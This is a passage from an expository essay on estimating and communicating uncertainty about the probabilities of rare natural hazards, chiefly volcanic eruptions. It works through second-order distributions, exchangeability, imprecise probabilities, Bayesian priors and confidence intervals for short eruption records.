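# Uncertainty about the Probability of Rare Extreme Events: Estimating, Using and Testing It, with Volcanic Eruptions as the Main Case

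## Forecast probabilities and the uncertainty about them

A probabilistic hazard forecast gives the chance that a damaging natural event, such as a volcanic eruption, an earthquake or a flood, will happen in a stated place and period. Forecasters usually report that chance as one number, the forecast probability. They derive it from records of past events, physical or statistical models, expert judgement, or a mixture of these. For common events such as rain, they can compare their probabilities with how often the event happens and correct them within months. Major eruptions are too rare for that at most volcanoes, so anyone who uses the forecast also needs to know how uncertain the probability is.

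Two volcanoes may each have a 15% chance of a major eruption in the coming year, with one figure based on a large set of observations and the other on the average of several models whose results differ widely. A user who receives only the 15% cannot tell which kind of forecast it is. Marzocchi and Montanari made this point about hazardous events in general in *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable, but ignoring them would be absurd*, a 2026 preprint they prepared with an Italian task force of scientists, communication experts and decision-makers.

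An invented example shows how much that user is missing. Suppose scientists at the well-recorded volcano can draw on 1,000 comparable one-year periods, 150 of which had a major eruption. Their forecast is 15%, with a range of about 13% to 17% from sampling error. At the poorly understood volcano, three equally trusted models give probabilities of 1%, 4% and 40%. The average is also 15%, although none of the models gives a value near it. Another year of data would barely change the forecast for the well-recorded volcano. At the other, a study that ruled out the highest model would lower the probability to 2.5%, and one that ruled out the two lower models would raise it to 40%.

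### Events, forecasts and predictions

A forecast needs to specify a place, a time window and a minimum size for the event, so that observers can later tell whether it happened. Rabaul, a volcano in Papua New Guinea, shows why the time window matters. Its unrest of 1983 to 1985 cost more than US$22 million, according to *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013), but the eruption came only ten years later. A forecaster who had given a high probability of eruption would have looked wrong if the window was the following twelve months, but right if it was fifteen years.

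Marzocchi and Montanari distinguish a forecast, which gives the probability of an event, from a prediction, which states whether the event will occur. Choosing a threshold and predicting the event whenever its probability is higher turns a forecast into a prediction, but the probability cannot be recovered from the prediction. Under this distinction, scientists supply the probability, and the officials accountable for the consequences choose the threshold.

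### Chance and ignorance

*Quantifying epistemic uncertainty in volcanology using structured expert judgment methods* (Bevilacqua, Aspinall and Neri, 2016) illustrates the two components of uncertainty with an unknown die that is equally likely to have 6 faces or 20. The probability of rolling more than 3 is 3/6 (50%) with the 6-faced die and 17/20 (85%) with the 20-faced die. Someone who does not know which die it is can give a mean probability of 67.5%, with a range from 50% to 85%.

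Even someone who has counted the die's faces cannot know the next roll. This randomness is aleatory variability. Not knowing how many faces the die has is epistemic uncertainty, and evidence reduces it. A roll of 11 shows that the die has 20 faces. A roll of 5 is weaker evidence because either die can produce it, but the 6-faced die does so one time in 6 and the 20-faced die only one time in 20. By Bayes' rule, a 5 raises the probability that the die has 6 faces from 50% to 77%, and the mean chance of beating 3 on the next roll falls from 67.5% to about 58%.

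For a bet on one roll, the unknown die is equivalent to a die with a known 67.5% chance of exceeding 3, but the two differ over repeated rolls. The probability that ten rolls all exceed 3 is about 2% for the known die and about 10% for the unknown one, because all ten rolls share the same unknown number of faces. A government that faces ten years of exposure to one badly understood volcano is in a similar position, because if the estimated annual probability is too low, it is too low in every one of those years.

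The division between chance and ignorance depends on the model. Marzocchi and Montanari note that a feature can count as random at one level of description and as a gap in knowledge at a finer one. For example, eruption dates that look random in a list of past eruptions might look less random to someone who could measure the pressure in the magma reservoir.

In the example of the die, the 50% and the 85% are possible values of the long-run frequency, the share of comparable trials in which the event would occur. For a volcano, the trials are time windows, and the possible frequencies form a continuous range. A second-order distribution assigns probabilities to the values in that range, though statisticians dispute what a probability of a probability means. The distribution is narrow for the well-recorded volcano and wide for the other, with a mean of 15% in both cases.

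Forecasters often summarise the distribution by a probability interval, such as the span from its 5th to its 95th percentile. For Campi Flegrei, a volcanic depression 12 km across on the edge of Naples, Bevilacqua and colleagues mapped the probability that the next vent would open at each location if an eruption occurred, giving the mean and both percentiles. The percentiles were typically about 30% above and below the local mean, so a mean of 2% per square kilometre would have a range of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%.

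### Severity and the simplest decision rule

A town needs to know how severe an eruption could be as well as how likely one is. The severity distribution gives the probabilities of different sizes or intensities if the event happens. Suppose the chance of an eruption this year is 15%, and one eruption in five would drop more than 300 kg of volcanic debris on each square metre of the town. The chance of such a load this year is then 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%.

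Repeating the calculation for every possible load produces a hazard curve. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, write it as

f(x) = Pr(X > x | H),

where X is the intensity at the site in the chosen period, x is any level of interest and H is the model. The curve falls as x rises, because heavier loads are less likely. Since a different model gives a different curve, epistemic uncertainty appears as a bundle of curves.

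Marzocchi and Montanari plot such a bundle for floods on the Kamp River in Austria. They fitted four standard statistical distributions to the yearly peak flows from 1951 to 2021. Averaging the four curves gives a 0.2% chance that the flow will exceed 347 cubic metres per second in any year, or once in 500 years on average. Because the record covers only 71 years, this estimate depends heavily on how each distribution extends beyond the data, where the choice among the four matters most.

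A decision-maker must still turn the probability into an action. In the simplest case, protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss L if it does. The expected loss without protection is p × L, where p is the forecast probability. Protection pays when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If protection costs 10 million and the preventable loss is 100 million, it pays when p is above 10%.

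Both 15% forecasts exceed that threshold, so under the rule officials should act at both volcanoes. At the well-recorded volcano, the whole range, 13% to 17%, is above 10%. At the other, two of the three models give probabilities well below 10%, so the decision to act depends on the third. The simple rule doesn't account for this difference, but an official who could wait a week for better data might take it into account.

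### Volcanic unrest and eruption size

Volcanologists call a volcano's behaviour unrest when it departs from the usual in a way that might lead to an eruption. The signs include earthquakes, swelling ground, gas emissions and rising temperatures. Phillipson and colleagues compiled reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. About half of the cases ended in eruption at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, and at large calderas, which are wide basins formed when the ground collapses. At shield volcanoes, which are broad and built mostly of lava, 78% did, but there were very few cases.

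These shares are rough. Phillipson and colleagues warn that observers may report unrest less consistently when no eruption follows, which would make the eruptive share look too high. They also had to count as non-eruptive any episode that had not led to an eruption by their cut-off date, which lowers the share.

Two scales describe the size of an eruption. Magnitude measures the erupted mass, while the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8, combines the volume of ejected material with the height of the eruption column. The US National Park Service, in *Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI)*, describes each step as a tenfold increase in size, except at the bottom of the scale, and cautions that the index is of little use for eruptions that mainly pour out lava. Turkey's mineral research agency, MTA, in *Eruption size*, treats the numbers on the two scales as roughly comparable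 and counts anything above 4 as a very large explosive event. Compared with the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, the 1912 eruption of Novarupta in Alaska released about 30 times as much magma, and the largest Yellowstone eruption, 2.1 million years ago, released about 10,000 times as much.

Much of the danger from explosive eruptions comes from tephra and pyroclastic flows, both of which the US Geological Survey defines in its *Volcano Hazards Program Glossary*. Tephra is rock of any size that an eruption throws into the air, from fine ash to large blocks. A pyroclastic flow is a mixture of gas, ash and rock fragments, typically hotter than 800°C, that travels at tens of metres per second. The intensity on a hazard curve might be the weight of tephra on a roof or the pressure of a flow against a wall.

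### Eruption forecasting in 2026

In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions across scales*, a survey of the field published in *Science* in May, Gudmundsson and Bean (2026) write that predicting the time, size and duration of an eruption is "still in its infancy". They say monitoring has improved considerably, but many volcanoes still have few instruments.

Cases summarised by the University of Iceland show that forecasting methods work better in some cases than in others. In Iceland, Eyjafjallajökull gave relatively clear signs before it erupted in 2010, but Hekla's immediate warning signs have sometimes lasted less than an hour. On the Reykjanes Peninsula in 2023, a large sheet of magma forced its way into the crust within hours and no eruption followed, yet comparable intrusions later led to eruptions.

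The size of an eruption is even harder to forecast than whether one will occur. Scientists detected clear warning signs before the eruptions at Holuhraun in Iceland in 2014 and at Kīlauea in Hawaii in 2018. They did not foresee that the ground above the magma reservoirs would collapse, and both eruptions grew about ten times larger than first expected. A forecaster could have given an excellent probability of eruption in both cases and still have badly misled people about how large the eruption would be.

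Forecasts are most successful at volcanoes that erupt often. At Stromboli and Etna in Italy, scientists can confidently forecast an outburst a few hours ahead, Maurizio Ripepe of the University of Florence told Quanta Magazine (*Will We Ever Be Able To Forecast Volcanic Eruptions Like Weather?*, 2026). Elsewhere, warnings depend on recognising patterns that came before past eruptions, and these patterns are often inconsistent. Researchers have equations for how lava and pyroclastic flows move above ground, but no equivalent account of what makes a magma reservoir fail.

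Volcanologists disagree about how much eruption forecasts can improve. Mike Poland of the US Geological Survey sees no reason why they could not one day resemble weather forecasts. For now, Tom Winder of the University of Iceland can imagine that only at exceptional volcanoes, such as the frequently active ones in Hawaii and Iceland. The answer depends largely on whether different volcanoes have enough physics in common for observations at one to inform forecasts at another.

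### Why rarity makes the problem hard

A volcano that seldom erupts provides little data for estimating its probability of eruption. Campi Flegrei, for example, last erupted in 1538, after more than 3,000 years of quiet. Even a century of perfect observation would do little to narrow the estimate for such a volcano. If the true chance of eruption were 0.1% a year, the probability of a hundred years without an eruption would be about 90%. If the chance were ten times higher, at 1% a year, that probability would still be about 37%, so a century without an eruption would be unsurprising in either case.

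Forecasters can enlarge the sample by adding older eruptions or eruptions from other volcanoes, but both have drawbacks. The geological record misses many eruptions and gives rounded sizes for others. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* explicitly accounts for both problems. Other volcanoes may differ in their magma, their underground passages and their typical eruptions, so forecasters have to judge which are similar enough to include.

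Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test because there are few events to compare them with. A single year can't refute a forecast of 15%, whether or not the volcano erupts. A weather service can collect hundreds of days on which it gave a 15% chance of rain and count how many were wet. Seismologists can partly make up for short records by pooling many sites, provided the shaking at one is independent of the shaking at another. Marzocchi and colleagues explain that pooling doesn't work for sites around a single volcano, because one eruption can cover them all at once. In 2021 they knew of no volcanic hazard model that had both enough independent data and a full enough description of its uncertainty to be formally tested.

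Forecast errors in either direction can have serious consequences. In 1991, about 250,000 people lived near Pinatubo in the Philippines. Scientists who had only weeks to study the volcano concluded that it tended to produce large eruptions, and the authorities ordered an evacuation a few days before the eruption peaked. The eruption killed more than 800 people, most of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash, and would have killed far more without the evacuation.

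In 1976, more than 70,000 people on Guadeloupe left their homes for four months. The volcano produced a series of steam explosions and then quietened, and nobody died. Phillipson and colleagues put the cost at about US$300 million at the time, 90% of it from the evacuation and the economic recovery. They also cite a later analysis by Gordon Woo, which found that the evacuation would have saved the lives of a substantial share of the evacuees if a major eruption had occurred.

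## Stating what the interval refers to

Before forecasters put an interval around a probability, they have to say which quantity the interval should contain. This is usually the long-run frequency of eruption, which is different for each choice of time window, size threshold and comparison group. The evidence is much better for some choices than for others.

Take an invented volcano with a complete record of 400 years. It erupted in 20 of those years, and in 4 of the 20 the eruption reached VEI 4 or more. The volcano showed unrest in 40 of the 400 years, including 3 of the 4 years with large eruptions. The same record supports all of these forecasts:

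| Event | Record used | Forecast probability | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any eruption next year | 20 of 400 years | 5.2% | 3.5% to 7.2% |
| VEI 4 or more next year | 4 of 400 years | 1.2% | 0.5% to 2.3% |
| VEI 4 or more within 50 years | 4 of 400 years | 45% | 22% to 68% |
| VEI 4 or more next year, given unrest | 3 of 40 years | 9.5% | 3% to 18% |

The calculation assumes that all frequencies are equally plausible before anyone counts the eruptions and that, for a given frequency, one year's outcome does not affect the next year's.

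Raising the size threshold cuts the yearly probability to about a quarter. It also makes the interval wider in relative terms, because there are only four large eruptions to count. The upper end goes from twice the lower end to nearly five times the lower end. Considering only years of unrest raises the probability almost eightfold. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Merging the two yearly figures for large eruptions into "between 0.5% and 18%" would misrepresent the difference between any year and a year of unrest as uncertainty about a single probability.

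Published forecasts can be misread in this way. Marzocchi and colleagues show distributions for the chance that, if an eruption occurs, more than 300 kg of tephra per square metre will fall at a site in Campi Flegrei. These distributions do not give the chance of that happening in any particular year.

### The experimental concept

*Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2014) proposes that scientists define the comparison group explicitly and separately from any forecasting model. This group, which the paper calls an experimental concept, consists of past and future observations that the scientists judge to be comparable.

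Marzocchi and colleagues define a yearly sequence for ashfall at a single site. They choose a load and write 1 for each year in which the ashfall exceeded that load at least once, and 0 for every other year. The sequence might begin 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and it continues into years that nobody has observed yet.

They then have to judge whether the order of the years matters. The sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable, so that 1, 0, 0 is as likely as 0, 0, 1. In the ashfall example, treating the sequence as exchangeable means assuming that eruptions or their explosive phases usually last less than a year, and that the gaps between them are mostly longer than a year and do not depend on one another. At a volcano whose eruptions come in clusters, a 1 would make another 1 more likely in the following year than in a distant one. The order would then matter,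 and the scientists would need a different sequence.

A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to a frequency. If a sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable however far it continues, the probability of any particular run of n years containing k ones is

Pr(e₁, …, eₙ) = ∫ φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ,

where φ is the long-run frequency of ones and p(φ) is its second-order distribution. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes the result as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. It is as if someone had picked a coin with an unknown bias φ and then tossed it once a year.

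Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. With the unknown die that has either 6 or 20 faces, the chance of rolling above 3 and then 3 or below is about 19%, and it is the same in the reverse order. But a first roll above 3 makes the 20-faced die more likely, which raises the chance that the second roll will exceed 3 from 67.5% to 72%. We learn from a record of eruptions in the same way.

No volcano lasts for ever, so an endless sequence is an idealisation. Zabell (1989) discusses a finite version by the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which the share of successes in a limited run of trials replaces an objective chance. If all shares are equally likely at the start and the first m trials succeed, the chance that the next one succeeds is (m + 1)/(m + 2), however long the run is. The long-run frequency of heavy ashfall can therefore be, for example, the share of the next thousand years that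 have heavy ashfall.

The theorem assumes exchangeability and provides no evidence for it. If the magma supply doubles next century, past years will not be comparable with future ones, and an interval calculated from past years may not contain the new frequency.

### Splitting the sequence by season

If the prevailing wind blows ash towards the site in winter and away from it in summer, the order of the half-years matters. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest using separate sequences for winters and summers, each with its own frequency. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. Swapping two winters doesn't change the probability of the record, but swapping a winter with a summer can change it.

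Suppose heavy ashfall occurred in 12 of 200 winters and 2 of 200 summers. If we pool the seasons and calculate as before, the forecast for a half-year is 3.7%, with an interval of 2.3% to 5.4%. Treating the seasons separately gives 6.4% for a winter (3.9% to 9.5%) and 1.5% for a summer (0.4% to 3.1%). An official planning for January would do better with the winter figure, although the pooled figure is correct for a half-year whose season is not specified.

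The split turns some of what looked like chance into a known effect of the season. Marzocchi and Montanari conclude that aleatory variability can be reduced, since it changes with how scientists choose to collect the data. But splitting also leaves less data for each estimate. The summer interval is based on two events, and its upper end is almost eight times its lower end. If the data were split further by wind direction, time since the last eruption and height of the ground, each window would eventually be in its own group, and there would be no frequency to estimate.

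### The dispute over uncertain probabilities

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether anyone can be uncertain about a probability. Marzocchi and Montanari trace the disagreement to two standard situations. Frequentists start from a repeatable experiment, such as rolling a die, while subjectivists start from a one-off event, such as a presidential election. An eruption resembles both, because each one is unique but volcanoes erupt repeatedly.

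*It's all in your head* (2026) quotes the slogan of de Finetti, a strict subjectivist, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", by which he meant that probabilities are beliefs and do not exist in the outside world. Lindley (2000) defends the same view in *The philosophy of statistics* and measures a belief by comparing it with a draw from an urn. If someone finds an eruption next year exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball from an urn with 15 red balls in 100, their probability of an eruption is 15%. Another person may have a different probability, and neither is the true one.

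On this view, "15%, with a range of 13% to 17%" makes little sense as a statement about next year's eruption. The range could mean that the forecasters find their own opinion hard to measure, but hazard scientists want it to describe how much is known about the volcano.

However, Lindley accepts a distribution over a frequency. He says that anyone who judges a sequence exchangeable is committed to a parameter, equal to the limiting share of ones, and a probability distribution for it. In a 1974 preface excerpted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, De Finetti described his theorem as a bridge between the subjective approach and the older one. A strict subjectivist can therefore accept the interval as long as it refers to the frequency. The probability for next year remains a single number, the mean of the distribution.

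Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches a similar position without starting from a frequency. He treats the uncertainty as being about a "definitive number", the number a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. Consistency then requires the probability of a single occurrence to be the mean of the distribution over that number, not the median. For the poorly understood volcano, whose three models give 1%, 4% and 40%, using the median would lower the forecast from 15% to 4%. Howard also concludes that the mean is the right number to use for any decision that cannot wait for more information.

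The width of the distribution affects how much the probability changes after an event. Howard's example is a group of nuclear power plants thought to be very safe, where the failure of one can greatly increase the probability of failure at another. Under the three models, if the volcano erupts this year and its long-run frequency stays the same, the probability for next year rises from 15% to 36%, because the eruption makes the 40% model much more probable. At the well-recorded volcano, it would stay at about 15%.

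Howard's definition is hard to apply because it is unclear how much the person is supposed to know. Someone who knew everything would know whether the volcano was going to erupt, so the definitive number would always be 0% or 100%. Howard avoids this by separating knowledge of the number from knowledge of the outcome, but there are many levels of knowledge between ignorance and complete knowledge. Suppose that at the well-recorded volcano, the pressure in the magma reservoir is low in seven years out of eight, when the chance of eruption is 5%, and high in the eighth, when it is 85%. The overall frequency is still 15%, and the record places it between 13% and 17%. But a forecaster who cannot measure the pressure could also say that the definitive number is either 5% or 85%. Both statements are correct, but a user can't make sense of either without knowing which quantity it describes.

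Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier (1996) reconciled uncertain probabilities with subjectivism by making that missing knowledge explicit. A person's probability depends on facts they do not know, such as the reservoir pressure in the last example or the number of faces on the unknown die. The distribution describes their uncertainty about those facts, so they need not be unsure of their own beliefs. This works well when forecasters can name the unknown fact, but less well when they have only a general suspicion that the models are poor.

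Marzocchi and Jordan choose the long-run frequency of the experimental concept as the stopping point. In *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (2018), they argue that a complete estimate of the chance of strong shaking has to be a distribution, because that chance is itself uncertain. Their choice has a practical advantage over giving a single definitive number, because future observations can, at least in principle, show that the frequency lies outside the stated distribution.

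Choosing the sequence of repetitions still requires judgement. When frequentists justify a method by its long-run performance, Lindley asks "what long run?", because the same data can belong to many imaginary sequences. An experimental concept specifies which sequence is meant. Another scientist may reasonably choose a different one, but because the choice is written down, others can object to it.

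Marzocchi and colleagues also argue that subjectivism makes it pointless to validate a model, because subjectivists regard all models as wrong. They cite Lindley, whose position is somewhat milder. He denies that anyone can reject a model without a better alternative, but he endorses de Finetti's method of penalising probabilities according to how far they were from the outcomes, and calls it an empirical check. He and Marzocchi and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about whether a model can fail on its own or only in comparison with another.

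Lindley also describes a danger of tying an interval to a frequency. Physicists who measure the gravitational constant often calculate its uncertainty from the scatter of repeated measurements. Later estimates usually fall outside the earlier limits, because measurements made in one laboratory can share a bias that the scatter does not reveal. Similarly, an interval calculated only from the number of eruptions in a catalogue does not account for the possibility that the catalogue is systematically incomplete.

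When the distribution comes from several models, its meaning also depends on what their weights represent. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, found that earthquake specialists interpret the weights in three ways: as the degree of confidence that a model is correct, that it is the best available, or that it is the one to use. If one of the three volcano models must be correct, the frequency can only be 1%, 4% or 40%. Marzocchi and colleagues instead treat the weights as measures of relative forecasting skill and the models as samples from a continuous distribution, so a frequency of 20% is possible even though no model gives it.

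### Sets of probabilities

Some theorists consider even a second-order distribution too precise. A forecaster who knows only that the models give values from 1% to 40% may have no grounds for saying how likely 10% is compared with 30%. In Peter Walley's 1991 theory, the forecaster can state just a lower and an upper probability, without a distribution between them. The lower probability is the most they would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the volcano erupts, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. They would neither buy nor sell at a price between the two.

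A range of this kind can look like a probability interval but mean something else. In a model that Walley published in 1996, the forecaster considers every starting opinion that carries as much weight as, say, two extra observations. If large eruptions occurred in 3 of 40 years of unrest, counting both extra years as quiet gives the lower probability, 3/42, or 7%, and counting both as eruptive gives the upper probability, 5/42, or 12%. This range shows how far the forecast for next year depends on the starting opinion. The interval calculated earlier from the same 40 years, 3% to 18%, shows where the long-run frequency might lie under one particular starting opinion.

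Lindley thinks the pair of numbers is an unnecessary complication. He argues that "probability alone contains a measure of its own precision", and says he has never met a case where upper and lower values fixed a real inadequacy. A full distribution does contain that measure, as the jump from 15% to 36% showed. But to write one down, a forecaster has to make all the fine comparisons that supporters of sets want to avoid. In a London School of Economics thesis, Bradley criticises the standard arguments that only a single probability is rational, and defends sets for problems such as designing flood defences before anyone knows how floods will change.

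The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, points out that someone who puts a probability between 60% and 80% would presumably be more confident of 55% to 85% and less confident of 65% to 75%. He therefore attaches a confidence weight to each bound, which produces nested intervals. The resulting curve resembles a second-order distribution but is not one, because its height indicates which of the nested intervals applies. Nau interprets the weights in terms of limits on the size of the bets a person would accept.

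Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had earlier proposed rating each probability in the set by its reliability, so that a decision-maker could ignore the least reliable ones. Nau notes that they did not explain how to determine the ratings. He also quotes another researcher who, after months of work on a related method, still could not write down a curve that accurately described anyone's probability. This difficulty is a serious drawback for a volcano observatory during a crisis.

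Possibility theory departs further from frequencies. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) applies it to severe-weather forecasts, where a category of risk might have a possibility of 0.7. This means that the category fits the evidence fairly well, not that it occurs 70% of the time. If no category has a higher possibility, the remaining 0.3 measures ignorance. Lindley rejects the theory because possibilities do not add up as probabilities do. If two mutually exclusive outcomes each have a possibility of 0.3, the possibility of one or the other happening is still 0.3.

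### A volcano in a state never seen before

Suppose a caldera that has been quiet for a thousand years starts to rise quickly, and its gases have a composition nobody has recorded there. This volcano's sequence of comparable windows is empty. In Walley's model, the range for the next year would run from 0% to 100%, which accurately describes the lack of data but doesn't help officials decide what to do.

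Forecasters can look for comparable episodes elsewhere. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest grouping analogue volcanoes, and point to a structured method for choosing them. The interval then refers to the frequency of eruption within that group. Suppose 15 of 30 episodes of unrest at calderas in general ended in eruption, as did 1 of 8 episodes at calderas that had been quiet for centuries. The larger group gives a probability of 50%, with an interval of 36% to 64%. The smaller one gives 20%, with an interval of 4% to 43%. The smaller group resembles the restless caldera more closely, but neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which group to use. A forecaster who trusts both equally could average them to get 35%, and should then report the spread of the combined distribution.

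Marzocchi and colleagues allow that, in an extreme case, experts can also act as models, each giving a subjective estimate of the frequency in a defined experimental concept. An organiser might ask them how many of 100 episodes like this one would end in eruption within a year. The experts must still agree on what "like this one" means, even though most of the 100 episodes are imaginary. Marzocchi and Montanari say that where there are few or no data, scientists can assess reliability only in principle, by judging whether the set of forecasts covers the different opinions in their field. The interval then mainly records informed opinion, and it may be narrow only because the experts all learned from the same few eruptions.

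Mosleh and Bier's approach may be more useful when the doubt is about a fact that forecasters can name. Scientists might put the chance of eruption at 40% if magma is causing the ground to rise and at 3% if hot water is. If they think there is a one in four chance that magma is the cause, the forecast probability is about 12%. The range from 3% to 40% shows how far the forecast could move once new measurements identify the cause, and it can be interpreted without a comparison group of unrest episodes. But the 3% and the 40% are themselves judgements, and they may be wrong if the volcano is behaving in a way nobody has seen before.

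## Estimating the probability from a short record

Even one dated eruption gives forecasters something to count, and standard formulas turn the count into a probability and an interval. The simplest approach divides the record into equal windows and notes which of them had an eruption. If the windows are exchangeable and the long-run frequency is φ, the number of eruptive windows k among n follows the binomial distribution:

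Pr(k | φ) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The forecaster also needs a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each value of φ was before the count. Statisticians often choose a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. A forecaster who starts from Beta(a, b) and counts k eruptive windows among n ends with Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

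(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* windows with an eruption and *b* without one to the record. Setting both to 1 makes all frequencies equally plausible at the start. The earlier forecasts for the invented volcano with a 400-year record used this prior. For example, 3 large eruptions in 40 years of unrest lead to Beta(4, 38), whose mean, 4/42, is the 9.5% given there. Forecasters who build a probability from several conditional steps can do the same calculation for each step.

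### One eruption in 500 years

Dividing time into years is a little arbitrary, and the Poisson model avoids it. Eruptions occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance of k eruptions in T years is

Pr(k | λ) = (λT)ᵏ exp(−λT) / k!.

The matching prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which here act as a extra eruptions in b extra years. After k eruptions in T years, the parameters become a + k and b + T. The mean rate is (a + k)/(b + T), and the forecast probability of at least one eruption in the next t years is

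1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))ᵃ⁺ᵏ.

A common starting point for estimating an eruption rate from a short record is the Jeffreys prior, which sets a to ½ and b to 0. It is appealing because forecasters get the same answer whether they work with the rate or with its reciprocal, the return period. Rougier and colleagues use it for the global eruption rate in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, and note that intervals from priors of this kind tend to contain the true value about as often as their stated probability.

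The result is a gamma distribution with parameters 1.5 and 500. The mean rate is 0.003 a year, with a 90% interval of about 0.00035 to 0.0078, so the upper end is 22 times the lower one. For the next 50 years, the forecast probability is 1 − (500/550)¹·⁵, or about 13%. Converting each end of the rate interval with 1 − exp(−50λ) gives a probability interval of about 2% to 32%.

Return periods can mislead here. The mean rate of 0.003 corresponds to one eruption in 333 years, but the mean of 1/λ under the same distribution is 1,000 years, because very low rates imply very long waits. With no eruptions in the record, that mean would be infinite. Partly for this reason, Rougier and colleagues prefer to report the probability of at least one event in a stated period.

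### How much the prior matters

With so little data, the choice of prior has a large effect. The table compares the results from four priors for the same volcano, and then for a 500-year record with no major eruption. Each cell gives the probability of an eruption in the next 50 years and its 90% interval.

| Prior | One eruption in 500 years | No eruption in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to each tenfold range of rates (a = 0, b = 0) | 9% (0.5% to 26%) | No valid distribution |
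| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = 0) | 13% (2% to 32%) | 5% (0.02% to 17%) |
| Equal weight to all rates (a = 1, b = 0) | 17% (3% to 38%) | 9% (0.5% to 26%) |
| Similar volcanoes, counted as 2 eruptions in 2,000 years (a = 2, b = 2,000) | 6% (2% to 12%) | 4% (0.7% to 9%) |

The first three priors are all meant to assume very little, yet the forecast nearly doubles from the first to the third. If the record were ten times longer and had ten eruptions, the same priors would give 9.5%, 9.9% and 10.4%, so the choice among them would matter little. The fourth prior adds information from other volcanoes. It gives the narrowest interval, but only because the forecaster has decided that those volcanoes are relevant and how much they should count.

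The prior matters most when the record has no eruptions. Under the Jeffreys prior, the upper end of the interval is then nearly 900 times the lower end. The lower end comes almost entirely from the prior, because 500 years without an eruption cannot show whether the rate is one eruption in 100,000 years or one in a million. The same 500 years are evidence against a high rate, so the upper end is more informative.

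### Intervals without a prior

Forecasters who don't want to choose a prior can use a confidence interval. This comes from a method designed to capture the true frequency in a stated share of repeated records, such as 90%. The textbook version takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. For one eruptive year in 500, this gives −0.13% to 0.53%, and a probability can't be negative. For a record with no eruptions, it gives exactly zero with no uncertainty at all.

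Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, uses the standard error that would apply at each candidate frequency instead of the one at p̂. The limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which for one year in 500 gives 0.045% to 0.89%. Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017), in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast Case of Regional Warning Center Japan*, set out both formulas. They cite a finding by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull that Wilson's interval is more accurate with 5 observations than the textbook one is with 100.

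The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. For a record with one eruptive year in 500, the lower limit is 0.01%, the frequency at which one or more eruptive years would have a 5% chance. The upper limit is 0.95%, the frequency at which one or none would have a 5% chance. The lower limit almost matches the lower end of the interval under the first prior in the table, and the upper limit almost matches the upper end under the third.

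For very rare events, Wilson's interval can be too narrow. Suppose the true rate is one eruption in 2,300 years. A 500-year record would contain no eruptions about 80% of the time, and Wilson's interval would then include the true rate. Otherwise, the record would contain at least one eruption, and the whole interval would lie above the true rate. The nominal 90% interval would therefore include the true rate only about 80% of the time. The exact interval would include it about 98% of the time, so it errs towards being too wide. That is usually the better error for a safety decision, although a needlessly wide interval also has drawbacks.

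When a record of n years contains no events, the exact method gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n on the yearly probability p, a result known as the rule of three. The limit is the value of p at which the chance of n quiet years, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. After 500 quiet years, it is about 3/500, or 0.6% a year. At that yearly probability, the chance of at least one major eruption in 50 years is 26%, so five centuries without one can't rule out a substantial risk within a lifetime.

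### Errors that the formulas leave out

All these intervals assume that the record is complete, the dates are right, and eruptions occur independently at a rate that will continue. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real records.

Missing eruptions make the estimated rate too low. Burgos, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) report in *A new perspective on eruption data completeness* that nearly 40% of the volcanoes in the Smithsonian Institution's global catalogue have no dated eruption in the Holocene, roughly the last 12,000 years. They also cite earlier work that put the chance of recording an eruption of magnitude 4 or larger at below 50% before 1600 and below 20% before 1100. To find when records improved, they took the first dated eruption of each of 865 volcanoes and looked for sudden jumps in how often these first eruptions appear. The jump came as late as 1964 in the southern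 Indian Ocean and as early as the year 200 in the Middle East and western Indian Ocean. They found no clear jump in Kamchatka.

If forecasters can estimate the chance that a past eruption is known today, they can allow for missing eruptions by reducing the length of the record. Suppose the last 200 years of the 500-year record are complete, but an eruption in the earlier 300 had only a 50% chance of being known today. The record then counts as 200 + 150 = 350 complete years. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 50-year probability rises from 13% to 18%, and the interval widens from 2%–32% to 2.5%–43%. The interval should be wider still, because the 50% is itself a guess.

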